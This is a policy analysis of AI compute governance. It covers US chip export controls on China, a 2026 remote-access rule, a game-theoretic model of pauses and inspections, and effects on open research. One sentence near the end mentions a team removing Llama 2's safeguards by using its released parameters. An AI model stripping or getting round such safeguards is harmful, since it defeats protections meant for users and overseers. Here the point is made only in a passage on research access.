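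Forethought leans towards the opposite approach of stopping the growth of compute and letting software improve slowly. This prevents a stockpile from forming. It is also easier to correct, since a government that finds it needs more compute can allow more chips, whereas one that has allowed too many would have to destroy valuable property. But better software erodes a compute limit, and secret projects could copy it. Forethought suggests favouring methods that work only at large scale or on specialised chips, which would be of little use to a small hidden cluster. It is unknown whether developers can find enough such methods, and Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer.

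## What export controls on AI chips have done

The United States has used export controls to restrict China's supply of AI chips since October 2022. These controls are the largest real-world test of limiting compute, though no government has capped training runs.

Export controls on AI chips differ from a safety cap in purpose and reach. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes them to protect national security. Its newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is meant to keep American computing power from helping foreign governments develop weapons or conduct cyber-espionage. The controls restrict buyers mainly by country and leave American developers free to train models of any size. They could therefore keep China behind, as intended, without slowing development of the most capable AI.

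### From the first rule to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) dates the first rule to 7 October 2022. The rule covered powerful AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections between chips to stay within the limits. In October 2023, BIS restricted those chips too and began requiring licences for chips sent to other countries for companies headquartered in China. But according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule did not expressly cover Chinese companies that rented the chips.

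The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, went much further. It would have let eighteen close allies buy chips fairly freely and given most other countries a quota each, by default about 50,000 H100s up to the end of 2027. China and other countries under a US arms embargo would have remained barred from buying them. The rule would also have restricted exports of the parameters of some very large closed models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It is therefore unknown whether worldwide quotas would have worked.

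Policy towards China also changed direction repeatedly. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits. In July it let sales resume. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20, provided the government received a 25 per cent cut. BIS began to consider such sales case by case in January 2026.

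Many members of Congress wanted stricter controls. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. Senate bills would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, ask the Commerce Department to track chips, and press allies to match American restrictions.

### The November 2026 rule

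BIS acted on remote access before Congress did. Its interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026, before the public had commented on it. A supplier or data centre operator now needs a licence if a data centre gives companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 using 16-bit numbers:

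1,000 × 16 = 16,000 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. At the working rate used earlier, 750 H100s would take 39 days to complete 10^24 FLOP and almost 13 months for 10^25. A Chinese company with the whole allowance to itself could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in a little over four months. The limit is still strict compared with earlier rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much in a small order without a licence.

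Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of the chips reaching prohibited users. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless the buyer is preapproved.

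Data centres that already served restricted customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. They don't need a licence for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to tell companies that its regulations did not cover cloud computing services, and that BIS had supported the House bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited renting chips to Chinese companies in this way, but a court might disagree.

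### How far behind Chinese developers are

Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI has since compared open-weight models with closed ones. In May 2026, it found that the best open models had been four months, or 8 points, behind since January. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Several of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the gap is also a rough guide to China's position.

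How many months Chinese models trail US ones depends on how the gap is measured. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 in November. Kimi was about eight months behind GPT-5 and five behind Gemini, and a straight line between the two US scores puts it nearly seven months behind. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers this smoothing because companies release models at irregular intervals. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so a gap of 8 points also corresponds to about seven months.

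Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from testers running open models through outside providers that degrade their performance.

Users may care less about the lag than about which tasks a model can do. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. By contrast, they thought nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025.

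### Whether the controls delayed Chinese AI

A lag of only four to seven months after four years of controls does not show that the controls failed. They may have caused all of the lag or none of it, depending on how far behind Chinese developers would have been with free access to chips. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first rule, so it can't show whether the gap was smaller before the controls.

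Training compute is more direct evidence, because the controls are supposed to reduce it. The estimates in this table come from Epoch AI, which calls those for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative.

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5×10^26 | 147 |
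| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 | 150 |
| gpt-oss-120B | United States | August 2025 | 4.9×10^24 | 141 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5×10^25 | 145 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 4.2×10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8×10^24 | 148 |

All three Chinese models used less compute than GPT-4, although they came out at least two and a half years later. GPT-5 used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. One would expect this if Chinese companies were short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

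Other causes could produce the same pattern. Many Chinese developers have less to spend than their American rivals, and gpt-oss-120B shows that a company with plenty of chips sometimes chooses a small training run. Unrestricted access to chips also isn't enough to reach the frontier. The French company Mistral faces no American embargo, but in May 2025 its Medium 3 model scored about 135, below the 139 scored by Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which had come out a week earlier.

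A developer can be severely short of compute and still be only a little behind the leader, because matching an ability later takes less compute than reaching it first. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for an ability tenfold each year, a developer with an eleventh of the leader's compute should be about a year behind. Chinese developers have lagged by less than that, perhaps because they learned from American models and published research. Benchmarks also test only one copy of a model, so they don't show whether its developer has enough chips to serve millions of customers or run thousands of experiments.

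The controls have probably delayed Chinese AI developers somewhat, but nobody can say whether by weeks or a year. Rental prices would be useful evidence, because if Chinese companies pay much more than others for an hour on the same chip, after allowing for power and taxes, the controls are restricting supply. Comparing the experiments that Chinese and American developers cancelled for lack of chips would be better evidence, but companies seldom publish such records.

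### Whether scarcity made developers more efficient

DeepSeek is the usual example of controls backfiring. It trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule, and reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours. The model is therefore evidence of a gap in that rule as well as of the company's skill.

Some of DeepSeek's engineering was a direct response to the controls. The H800's connections to other chips were slow, so DeepSeek wrote software that moved data between chips while they were still calculating. It would have had less reason to do this with unrestricted H100s. Other ways to save compute, such as using only part of the model for each word, were in use before the controls, and developers everywhere have reason to adopt them because chips are expensive.

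If scarcity has made Chinese developers unusually efficient, they should get better results than others from the same compute. In mid-2025, DeepSeek released a model that scored 142 with 4.0×10^24 FLOP, and Alibaba released one that scored 146 with 4.8×10^24. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scored 141 with 4.9×10^24. These scores suggest a small Chinese advantage at most, since the margins of error overlap and OpenAI had a commercial reason not to give away its best methods.

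Without controls, Chinese developers would probably have found many of the same ways to save compute, though more slowly, and used them on larger models. Researchers could test this by separating methods that work around the weaknesses of restricted chips from those that save compute on any chip. If the controls were the main cause, the workarounds should account for most of the efficiency gain.

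### Growth of Chinese chipmaking

China was building up its chip industry before 2022. Huawei launched an AI chip in 2019, and in 2020 the United States cut the company off from its main manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. The later controls increased demand for Chinese AI chips, because customers could no longer buy the best American ones. But they also made Chinese chips harder to produce by restricting China's access to the machines needed to make them.

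Without the controls, China would still have subsidised its chipmakers, but more of its AI companies would have stayed with Nvidia. China can still import ordinary DRAM, the working memory in computers, yet one of its memory makers, CXMT, is aiming for 30 per cent of the DRAM market by 2030, according to a headline in Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. An embargo on finished chips therefore can't be the only reason for Chinese expansion. If Chinese AI chips gained market share much faster than products like DRAM, the controls would be a likelier explanation for their growth.

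Allowing some American chips into China could slow the shift to Chinese ones, which is one argument for the H200 permissions. The same chips would help Chinese developers train better models, so the policy's two aims conflict.

### Smuggling and rented servers

Smugglers can move chips into China through intermediaries in other countries. The most prominent case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. ABC News reports that the company is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China and that US officials are investigating whether it broke export law. The Commerce Department began its investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Tom's Hardware also mentions the recent discovery of B300 chips in a data centre used by China Telecom.

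Individual cases can't show how many chips get through export controls. Comparing a country's chip imports with the electricity its data centres use would give a better estimate. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose both. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 10,000 missing H100s would leave power use 14 megawatts below the level that imports imply. Chips waiting for installation would create a similar gap, so inspectors would still have to visit.

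Smuggling weakens the export controls but doesn't prove them useless. Without the controls, Chinese companies could have imported the same chips legally, and might have bought many more, at lower prices and with technical support.

Renting compute abroad was a larger gap in the rules because companies could do it openly. National Law Review reports that demand for advanced chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where data centres served Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers. Chinese companies could therefore still use some of the compute that the controls kept out of China. But they had to send their data abroad and risked losing access if Washington changed the rules, as it did in November.

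Shortly before the rule, Nvidia had told data centre operators that at least 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. That would still have let a very large data centre sell tens of thousands of chips' worth of compute to Chinese customers.

The rule makes it possible to test how much renting mattered. If rented chips were important, Chinese developers should train smaller models or release them more slowly after February 2027. Researchers would have to account for licences that BIS grants, chips that companies bought earlier and growth in China's own chip supply. A slowdown at companies that had rented heavily, but not at those with their own chips, would be strong evidence that renting mattered.

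### Lost sales

The controls have cost American companies sales in China. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion in the quarter to April 2025, mainly for H20 chips and materials it could no longer use once the government required a licence. It had designed the H20 for China, so there were few other buyers.

Nvidia probably lost less revenue on other chips than the blocked sales would have brought in. Its data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026, and customers were competing for its chips. In a shortage, Nvidia can sell most of the chips China can't buy to other customers. Without controls, it would have had more Chinese customers but fewer chips for American ones. Data on waiting lists and unsold stock would show how much revenue it lost.

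The controls could do more harm if supply catches up with demand. Chinese developers who have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips may not return to Nvidia even if the US government lets them.

### What carries over to a safety cap

Restricting who owns chips isn't enough if people who can't own them can still rent them. BIS didn't explicitly limit renting until more than four years after its first rule, and a rental industry grew in the meantime. A safety cap would have to cover rented compute from the start.

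Suppliers will also design products to fit just inside a technical limit, as Nvidia did with the H800, so regulators need to be able to revise limits quickly. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make that difficult.

Enforcing export controls competes with a government's other aims. According to ABC News, Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. A domestic safety cap could face even more pressure, because it would restrict the country's own largest companies.

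China's short lag in AI is a poor guide to how long a worldwide cap would delay AI, because export controls restrict developers who can learn from unrestricted leaders. If a cap stopped the leaders as well, nobody would have a newer model to copy.

Inspection might also be easier under a cap. American officials can't search Chinese data centres for smuggled chips, and Beijing has little reason to help them. A domestic regulator could demand access to data centres, and under a treaty both countries would have agreed to inspections.

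Export controls can preserve an American lead even if tens of thousands of chips leak, because American companies have many more. But a compute cap meant to prevent a catastrophe has less room for failure, because one hidden cluster large enough to train a dangerous model could defeat it.

Export controls also don't slow the frontier, and they may speed it up by leaving more chips for American companies.

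## What one country's restraint does if a rival continues

A safety cap, unlike export controls, holds back a country's own developers. Critics therefore object that a less careful rival could take the lead. The world would then get the same dangerous systems a little later, from developers who had done less to make them safe, and the country with the cap would have less say in how anyone used them.

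The US government makes a version of this objection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The objection applies most directly to one-country plans like the Sanders bill. A treaty that binds both countries avoids it only if each can tell whether the other is cheating.

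### Why a slower leader slows its followers

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese developers distil American models and use methods that Americans discovered, so a halt would leave them with less to copy. If China came close to taking the lead, American companies could speed up again.

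The project also argues that American companies can't yet stop a foreign government from stealing their models. If a company races to build a superhuman system, China might steal it almost immediately, so a company that slowed down and improved its security might end up with a longer lead. The project accepts that if security doesn't improve in the meantime, slowing down early would probably use up some of the lead.

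Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends his model of compute floors to two countries. The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × gap

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Suppose a follower is 60 points behind and advances 10 points a month, 8 from diffusion and 2 from its own research. At that pace it is six months behind. If the leader halts, the follower has less to learn as it gets closer. Halfway there, diffusion adds only 4 points a month, and near the end the follower advances at little more than 2. The time it needs to catch up is:

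ln(1 + 8 ÷ 2) ÷ (8 ÷ 60) ≈ 12 months

In Gan's full model, the follower's research also speeds up as its compute grows and its models improve. A follower six months behind gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted.

Gan derived the 81 per cent diffusion share from the AI Futures Project's six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time, so it doesn't independently confirm the project's estimate. In the simpler version of the model, a 12-month catch-up implies a diffusion share of 94 per cent if the lead is four months, but only 58 per cent if it is eight.

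The 81 per cent figure may be too high. Gan's follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow. By Epoch AI's estimates, training Kimi K2.5 took about 9 per cent as much compute as training GPT-5. One training run is a poor measure of a country's research, but if Chinese developers had 9 per cent of the leader's research compute, Gan's square-root rule would give them about 30 per cent of its pace. When he tested a follower at 27 per cent of the leader's pace, it caught up in nine months instead of 12.

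In the main calibration, a leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead by using only 0.85 per cent of its compute for research. But at that level the follower catches up just as the leader finishes, which leaves the leader no time to respond if anything goes wrong.

### Why some domestic rules raise the world's risk

In Gan's model, either country can cause a catastrophe, and the follower builds up safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. The table gives the probability of catastrophe under different rules the leader could adopt while the follower races. In the middle column, the danger ends everywhere once one country has AI that surpasses the best human experts. In the last column, each country remains dangerous until it reaches that level itself.

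| Rule in the leading country | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Each country is dangerous until it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with more safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Compute floors: 25% for safety, 70% for customers | 41% | 86% |
| 25% for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| AI research may use only older models | 87% | 97% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

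Without a rival, the ceiling would lower the leader's own probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, and the older-models rule would lower it to 68 per cent. If a rival continues, both rules raise the world's probability of catastrophe above the 80 per cent of an unrestrained race.

The difference comes from when each rule slows the leader. A risk ceiling slows it mostly late, when AI is very capable and each month is dangerous. The follower then nearly catches up, so two countries run highly dangerous systems at the same time. Compute floors spread the delay over the whole period, so more of it comes while AI is weaker.

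This counts against the AI Futures Project's preference for a risk ceiling, which is based on its view that extra time is most valuable late. The project would relax its ceiling if China sped up, whereas the ceiling in Gan's model stays the same whatever the follower does. An adjustable ceiling might do better, but it would loosen when the danger was greatest.

The last column is a more serious problem for anyone who favours restraint by one country. The 12-month pause looks very effective if the first country to finish can end the danger everywhere, for instance by intervening against the other's programme. Gan says this is an assumption, not a result. Without it, the pause lowers the probability only from 99 to 94 per cent, because the follower still has to get through the dangerous period with poor safety methods. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader, the figure after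 a pause would be 62 per cent. If the follower kept its slower programme but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the figure would be 47 per cent. A country that pauses alone therefore has good reason to publish its safety research.

The leader can also try to slow the follower. Halving diffusion, through better security against theft and distillation, would lengthen the catch-up time by almost three months. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, a rough stand-in for export controls, would add a month and a half. Gan doesn't estimate what either would cost.

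### Why a joint pause gets harder to keep

If both countries stop capability research for 12 months and continue safety research, the probability of catastrophe is 27 per cent, hardly better than the 29 per cent when the leader pauses alone. But a joint pause can last longer. A 24-month pause lowers the probability to 7 per cent, and a 36-month pause lowers it to 2.3 per cent. These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger. Without that assumption, the probability with a 24-month pause is 79 per cent.

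A longer pause also gives each country more time to cheat. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and takes less time to overtake the halted leader. The leader therefore has less time to discover the programme and restart, even though its visible lead hasn't changed.

He then asks whether both countries would join the pause and keep to it. He gives each a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it succeeds, while one that keeps pausing as its rival advances gets 0.6. If inspectors find a secret programme in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0.

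Inspections have to be good enough to make cheating a bad bet. Gan measures them by m, the rate at which they would uncover a secret programme each month. The minimum depends on the time available, w:

minimum m = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ w ≈ 0.383 ÷ w

Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause before paying for inspections, which cost it 27 × m. The most it will accept is therefore:

maximum m = 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.056

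The minimum exceeds the maximum once the follower needs less than 6.89 months to catch up.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Minimum m | Payoff after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Until month 18.9, both countries would agree to cooperate and neither would gain by cheating. By month 24, good enough inspections would cost so much that both would rather race.

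Several changes to the agreement or to the assumptions move that date:

| Change | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
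| The leader would get 55% of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer. Gan uses the reduction from his simulations to lower the risk he had assumed for a joint pause from 10 to 6.8 per cent. Both countries then have more to lose by cheating and will pay more for inspections. When inspections cost half as much, cooperation doesn't break down at month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36 months remains for a country that cheats to overtake its rival before the scheduled restart, and the model no longer applies.

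The last row matters if China narrows the gap in chips. A follower with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much inspection as in the main example. An agreement could still start if inspections cost half as much.

In the model, catch-up time falls only because compute grows. If the agreement also stopped both countries from adding chips, as Forethought suggested for a different reason, a secret programme would need at least as long to catch up in the second year as in the first, unless researchers found better methods. A limit on new chips would therefore address the problem more directly than increasingly intensive inspections.

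### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs as an illustration, and nobody has evidence of how much either government values survival or control of AI. He also assumed much less danger in the payoffs than in his simulations. When he uses the simulated risks, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the leader would rather keep waiting than restart. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible until six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. Cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a risk of 25 per cent instead of 75, the countries have less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement fails almost at once.

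The model derives the follower's catch-up time but assumes that the time available to answer a secret American advance is fixed at 12 months. If growing compute also shortens the time available to answer, the last supportable month may be 12.4 instead of 18.9.

Gan's standard for inspections is also low. At the minimum level that meets it, a country that cheats has a 68 per cent chance of succeeding. Inspections at that level make cheating unprofitable on average, but few governments would rely on them for their security. For an even chance of discovering cheating in time, m would have to be ln(2) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.058 at the start, slightly more than either country would pay for.

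Overtaking the leader may not be decisive. In the calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the halted leader, then slows down because it no longer has a more advanced country to learn from. The leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the final level first. Cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps for military advantage.

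I would therefore not plan a treaty around month 18.9.

If chips pile up during a pause, inspectors have less time to catch a violator. The direction of this effect is more believable than its estimated date.

Better measurements could narrow the range. Researchers could estimate diffusion by training similar models with and without data from a leading American model and comparing the results. They could also check whether Chinese progress slows when American companies withhold a model. An estimate of China's total research compute would show how fast it could advance alone. The two governments could test inspections by each hiding a cluster and timing how long the other's inspectors take to find it, which would also show what inspections cost. Drills could measure how quickly a halted company can restart.

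### Where US–China talks stand

The US and Chinese governments are discussing much less than a pause. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網) gives the scheduled date as 27 November.

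The most concrete plan is a direct channel for the US and China to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Bessent also expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that officials haven't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

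Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump said both leaders favoured at least minimal safety measures but had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's Czech report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Trump also opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

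None of these publicly reported steps would let either country count the other's chips or inspect its data centres. A warning channel could help after an accident, but a cheating government wouldn't use it to report itself. Exchanging test methods might lead to matched safety research, though Gan's extra months depend on inspectors verifying that research.

Informal talks between experts may get further. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) quotes a retired American general who says years of such meetings made possible the two countries' agreement that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Official contacts are also growing. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported in early December that Trump and Xi were due to meet within days for the fourth time that year. Their militaries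 are working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but differing views within the US administration have slowed the work.

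## Effects on competition and open research

Limits and subsidies also shift the balance between companies and researchers within a country. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle already held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Most of them rent chips to other AI companies. This lets a developer use far more compute than it owns, but makes it dependent on suppliers that often sell competing models.

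*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) explains that a company with more compute can build better models, which attract customers whose payments finance the next generation of chips. Restricting compute could break this cycle, or it could protect the companies that are already ahead.

### Who gains and who loses

| Instrument | Likely to gain | Likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
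| Cap on training runs | Developers below the limit; for a time, owners of existing models above it | Companies that had planned larger runs |
| Licence | Companies that can spread its cost over large sales | Small developers above the threshold |
| Export control | Buyers in other countries; chipmakers in the target country | Exporters; start-ups in the target country |
| Tax on chip rentals | Companies that own their chips | Companies that rent them |
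| Compute floor | Safety researchers; rivals who can read the published work | Frontier companies; newcomers without customers |
| Compute subsidy | Recipients and their suppliers | Other users, if chips are scarce and prices rise |

A ceiling on training runs narrows the leaders' advantage if they are the only companies that would have exceeded it. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the level in the Sanders bill, a company that had planned a run of 10^27 FLOP would have to make it a hundred times smaller, while one that had planned 5×10^24 FLOP could proceed unchanged. The larger company would still have more customers, more data and more chips for experiments, but it couldn't build a lead through a much larger training run.

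The same ceiling protects models that are already on sale. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6×10^25 FLOP. If OpenAI may keep selling it, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow, no rival can legally train another model of that size. The protection lasts until better methods let someone match GPT-5 within the limit. If the compute needed for an ability falls tenfold a year, that takes:

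log₁₀(6.6×10^25 ÷ 10^25) ≈ 0.82 years, or about ten months

For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, it takes two years. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would make the protection last longer.

A licence is more likely to favour large companies because part of its cost is fixed. Suppose tests, paperwork and lawyers cost $2 million per model, whatever its size. That figure is invented, but any fixed cost produces the same pattern. The table compares this $2 million with the cost of renting H100s at $2.74 an hour.

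| Training compute | Chip rental | Increase from a $2 million licence |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.9 million | 105% |
| 10^25 FLOP | $19 million | 11% |
| 10^26 FLOP | $190 million | 1% |
| 10^27 FLOP | $1.9 billion | 0.1% |

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would exempt the developers for whom the fee matters most. Permit delays are harder to fix. A large company can sell its older models while it waits, but a start-up with one model may have no income until its permit arrives.

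No government has licensed frontier training, so the closest evidence on who suffers from a restriction comes from export controls. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, observe that the controls have tended to hurt start-ups in China, while larger firms could stockpile the best chips. They don't quantify the difference. Any government that announced a limit on chip supply in advance would give rich companies the same chance to stockpile.

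Taxes and floors can also put newcomers at a disadvantage. A tax on rentals would not apply to companies that use their own chips, so it would fall mainly on developers that rent from the big cloud companies. A yearly allowance would protect only the smallest of these developers. Under the 70/25 rule, a frontier company has to use 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers. A start-up training its first model has no customers, so it would have to find some before it grew large enough for the rule to apply.

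### Which rules would end open-weight releases

A cap would directly restrict few academics. Most academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had at most eight chips, and eight H100s running for a year complete about 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the strictest proposed ban. A cap would affect researchers more through the open-weight models they download from companies.

Three recent open models, gpt-oss-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, each took between 4×10^24 and 6×10^24 FLOP to train. The draft treaty's ban at 10^24 FLOP would have stopped all three. The limits of 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP in the other proposals would have allowed them, though open models would soon reach 10^25 if developers kept scaling up.

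Other rules could end open releases of models of any size. The Sanders bill would let officials order a company to disable a dangerous system, but a company cannot disable copies that other people have downloaded. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for any change that makes a model more capable, and the developer of an open model could not enforce that requirement. A cautious regulator would probably refuse to approve open releases under either scheme.

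Outside researchers would lose much of their research material. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) measures academics' growing reliance on BERT, a language model that Google released openly in 2018. At NeurIPS, a major AI conference, the number of papers that used or studied BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3 per cent of the conference's papers. Safety researchers rely on open models too. The team that removed Llama 2's safeguards needed the model's parameters, and Anthropic's automated researchers needed those of the small models they retrained to correct faults.

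How much open research loses depends on whether closed models keep improving. If a cap stops everyone, today's open models stay about as close to the best closed ones as they are now, and researchers can keep learning from them for years. If licensed companies continue and open releases stop, the models that outsiders can examine fall another year behind every year. A licensing system that permits only closed models would therefore harm outside scrutiny more than a general halt would.

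Supporters of a strict cap have reasons to accept, or even want, an end to open releases. Nobody can recall a released model, and each stronger release would give a better starting point to any small group with undeclared chips. This is a good argument against releasing a model with clearly dangerous abilities, but a much weaker one against releasing models that add little to what anyone can already download. A ban in the United States alone would also leave strong Chinese models available, and American researchers and start-ups would become more dependent on them.

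### The gap between universities and companies

Universities used to train many of the largest AI models. Besiroglu's group studied the top quarter of 650 notable models, ranked by compute for their time. Academic laboratories built about 65 per cent of these in the early 2010s, but only about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams working entirely in industry accounted for 81 per cent. The group also compared the hardware used for 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, and found that teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as that of other teams.

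The divide also exists among universities. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They found that large technology firms and universities ranked in the world's top 50 increased their presence at these conferences after deep learning took off in 2012. They attribute the widening gap between large firms and lower-ranked universities to unequal access to compute.

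Newer figures show an even wider gap. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models in 2024 and that Epoch AI identified none from academia. Epoch AI also found that the private sector's share of AI computing capacity rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. Public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year and private ones by 2.7, so the ratio of private to public capacity rose by 50 per cent a year.

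University spending on computing research is becoming more concentrated as well. Allen and Taufer report that in the latest year of an American survey, research spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million at the 90th percentile of computing departments but hardly changed at the 25th percentile and below.

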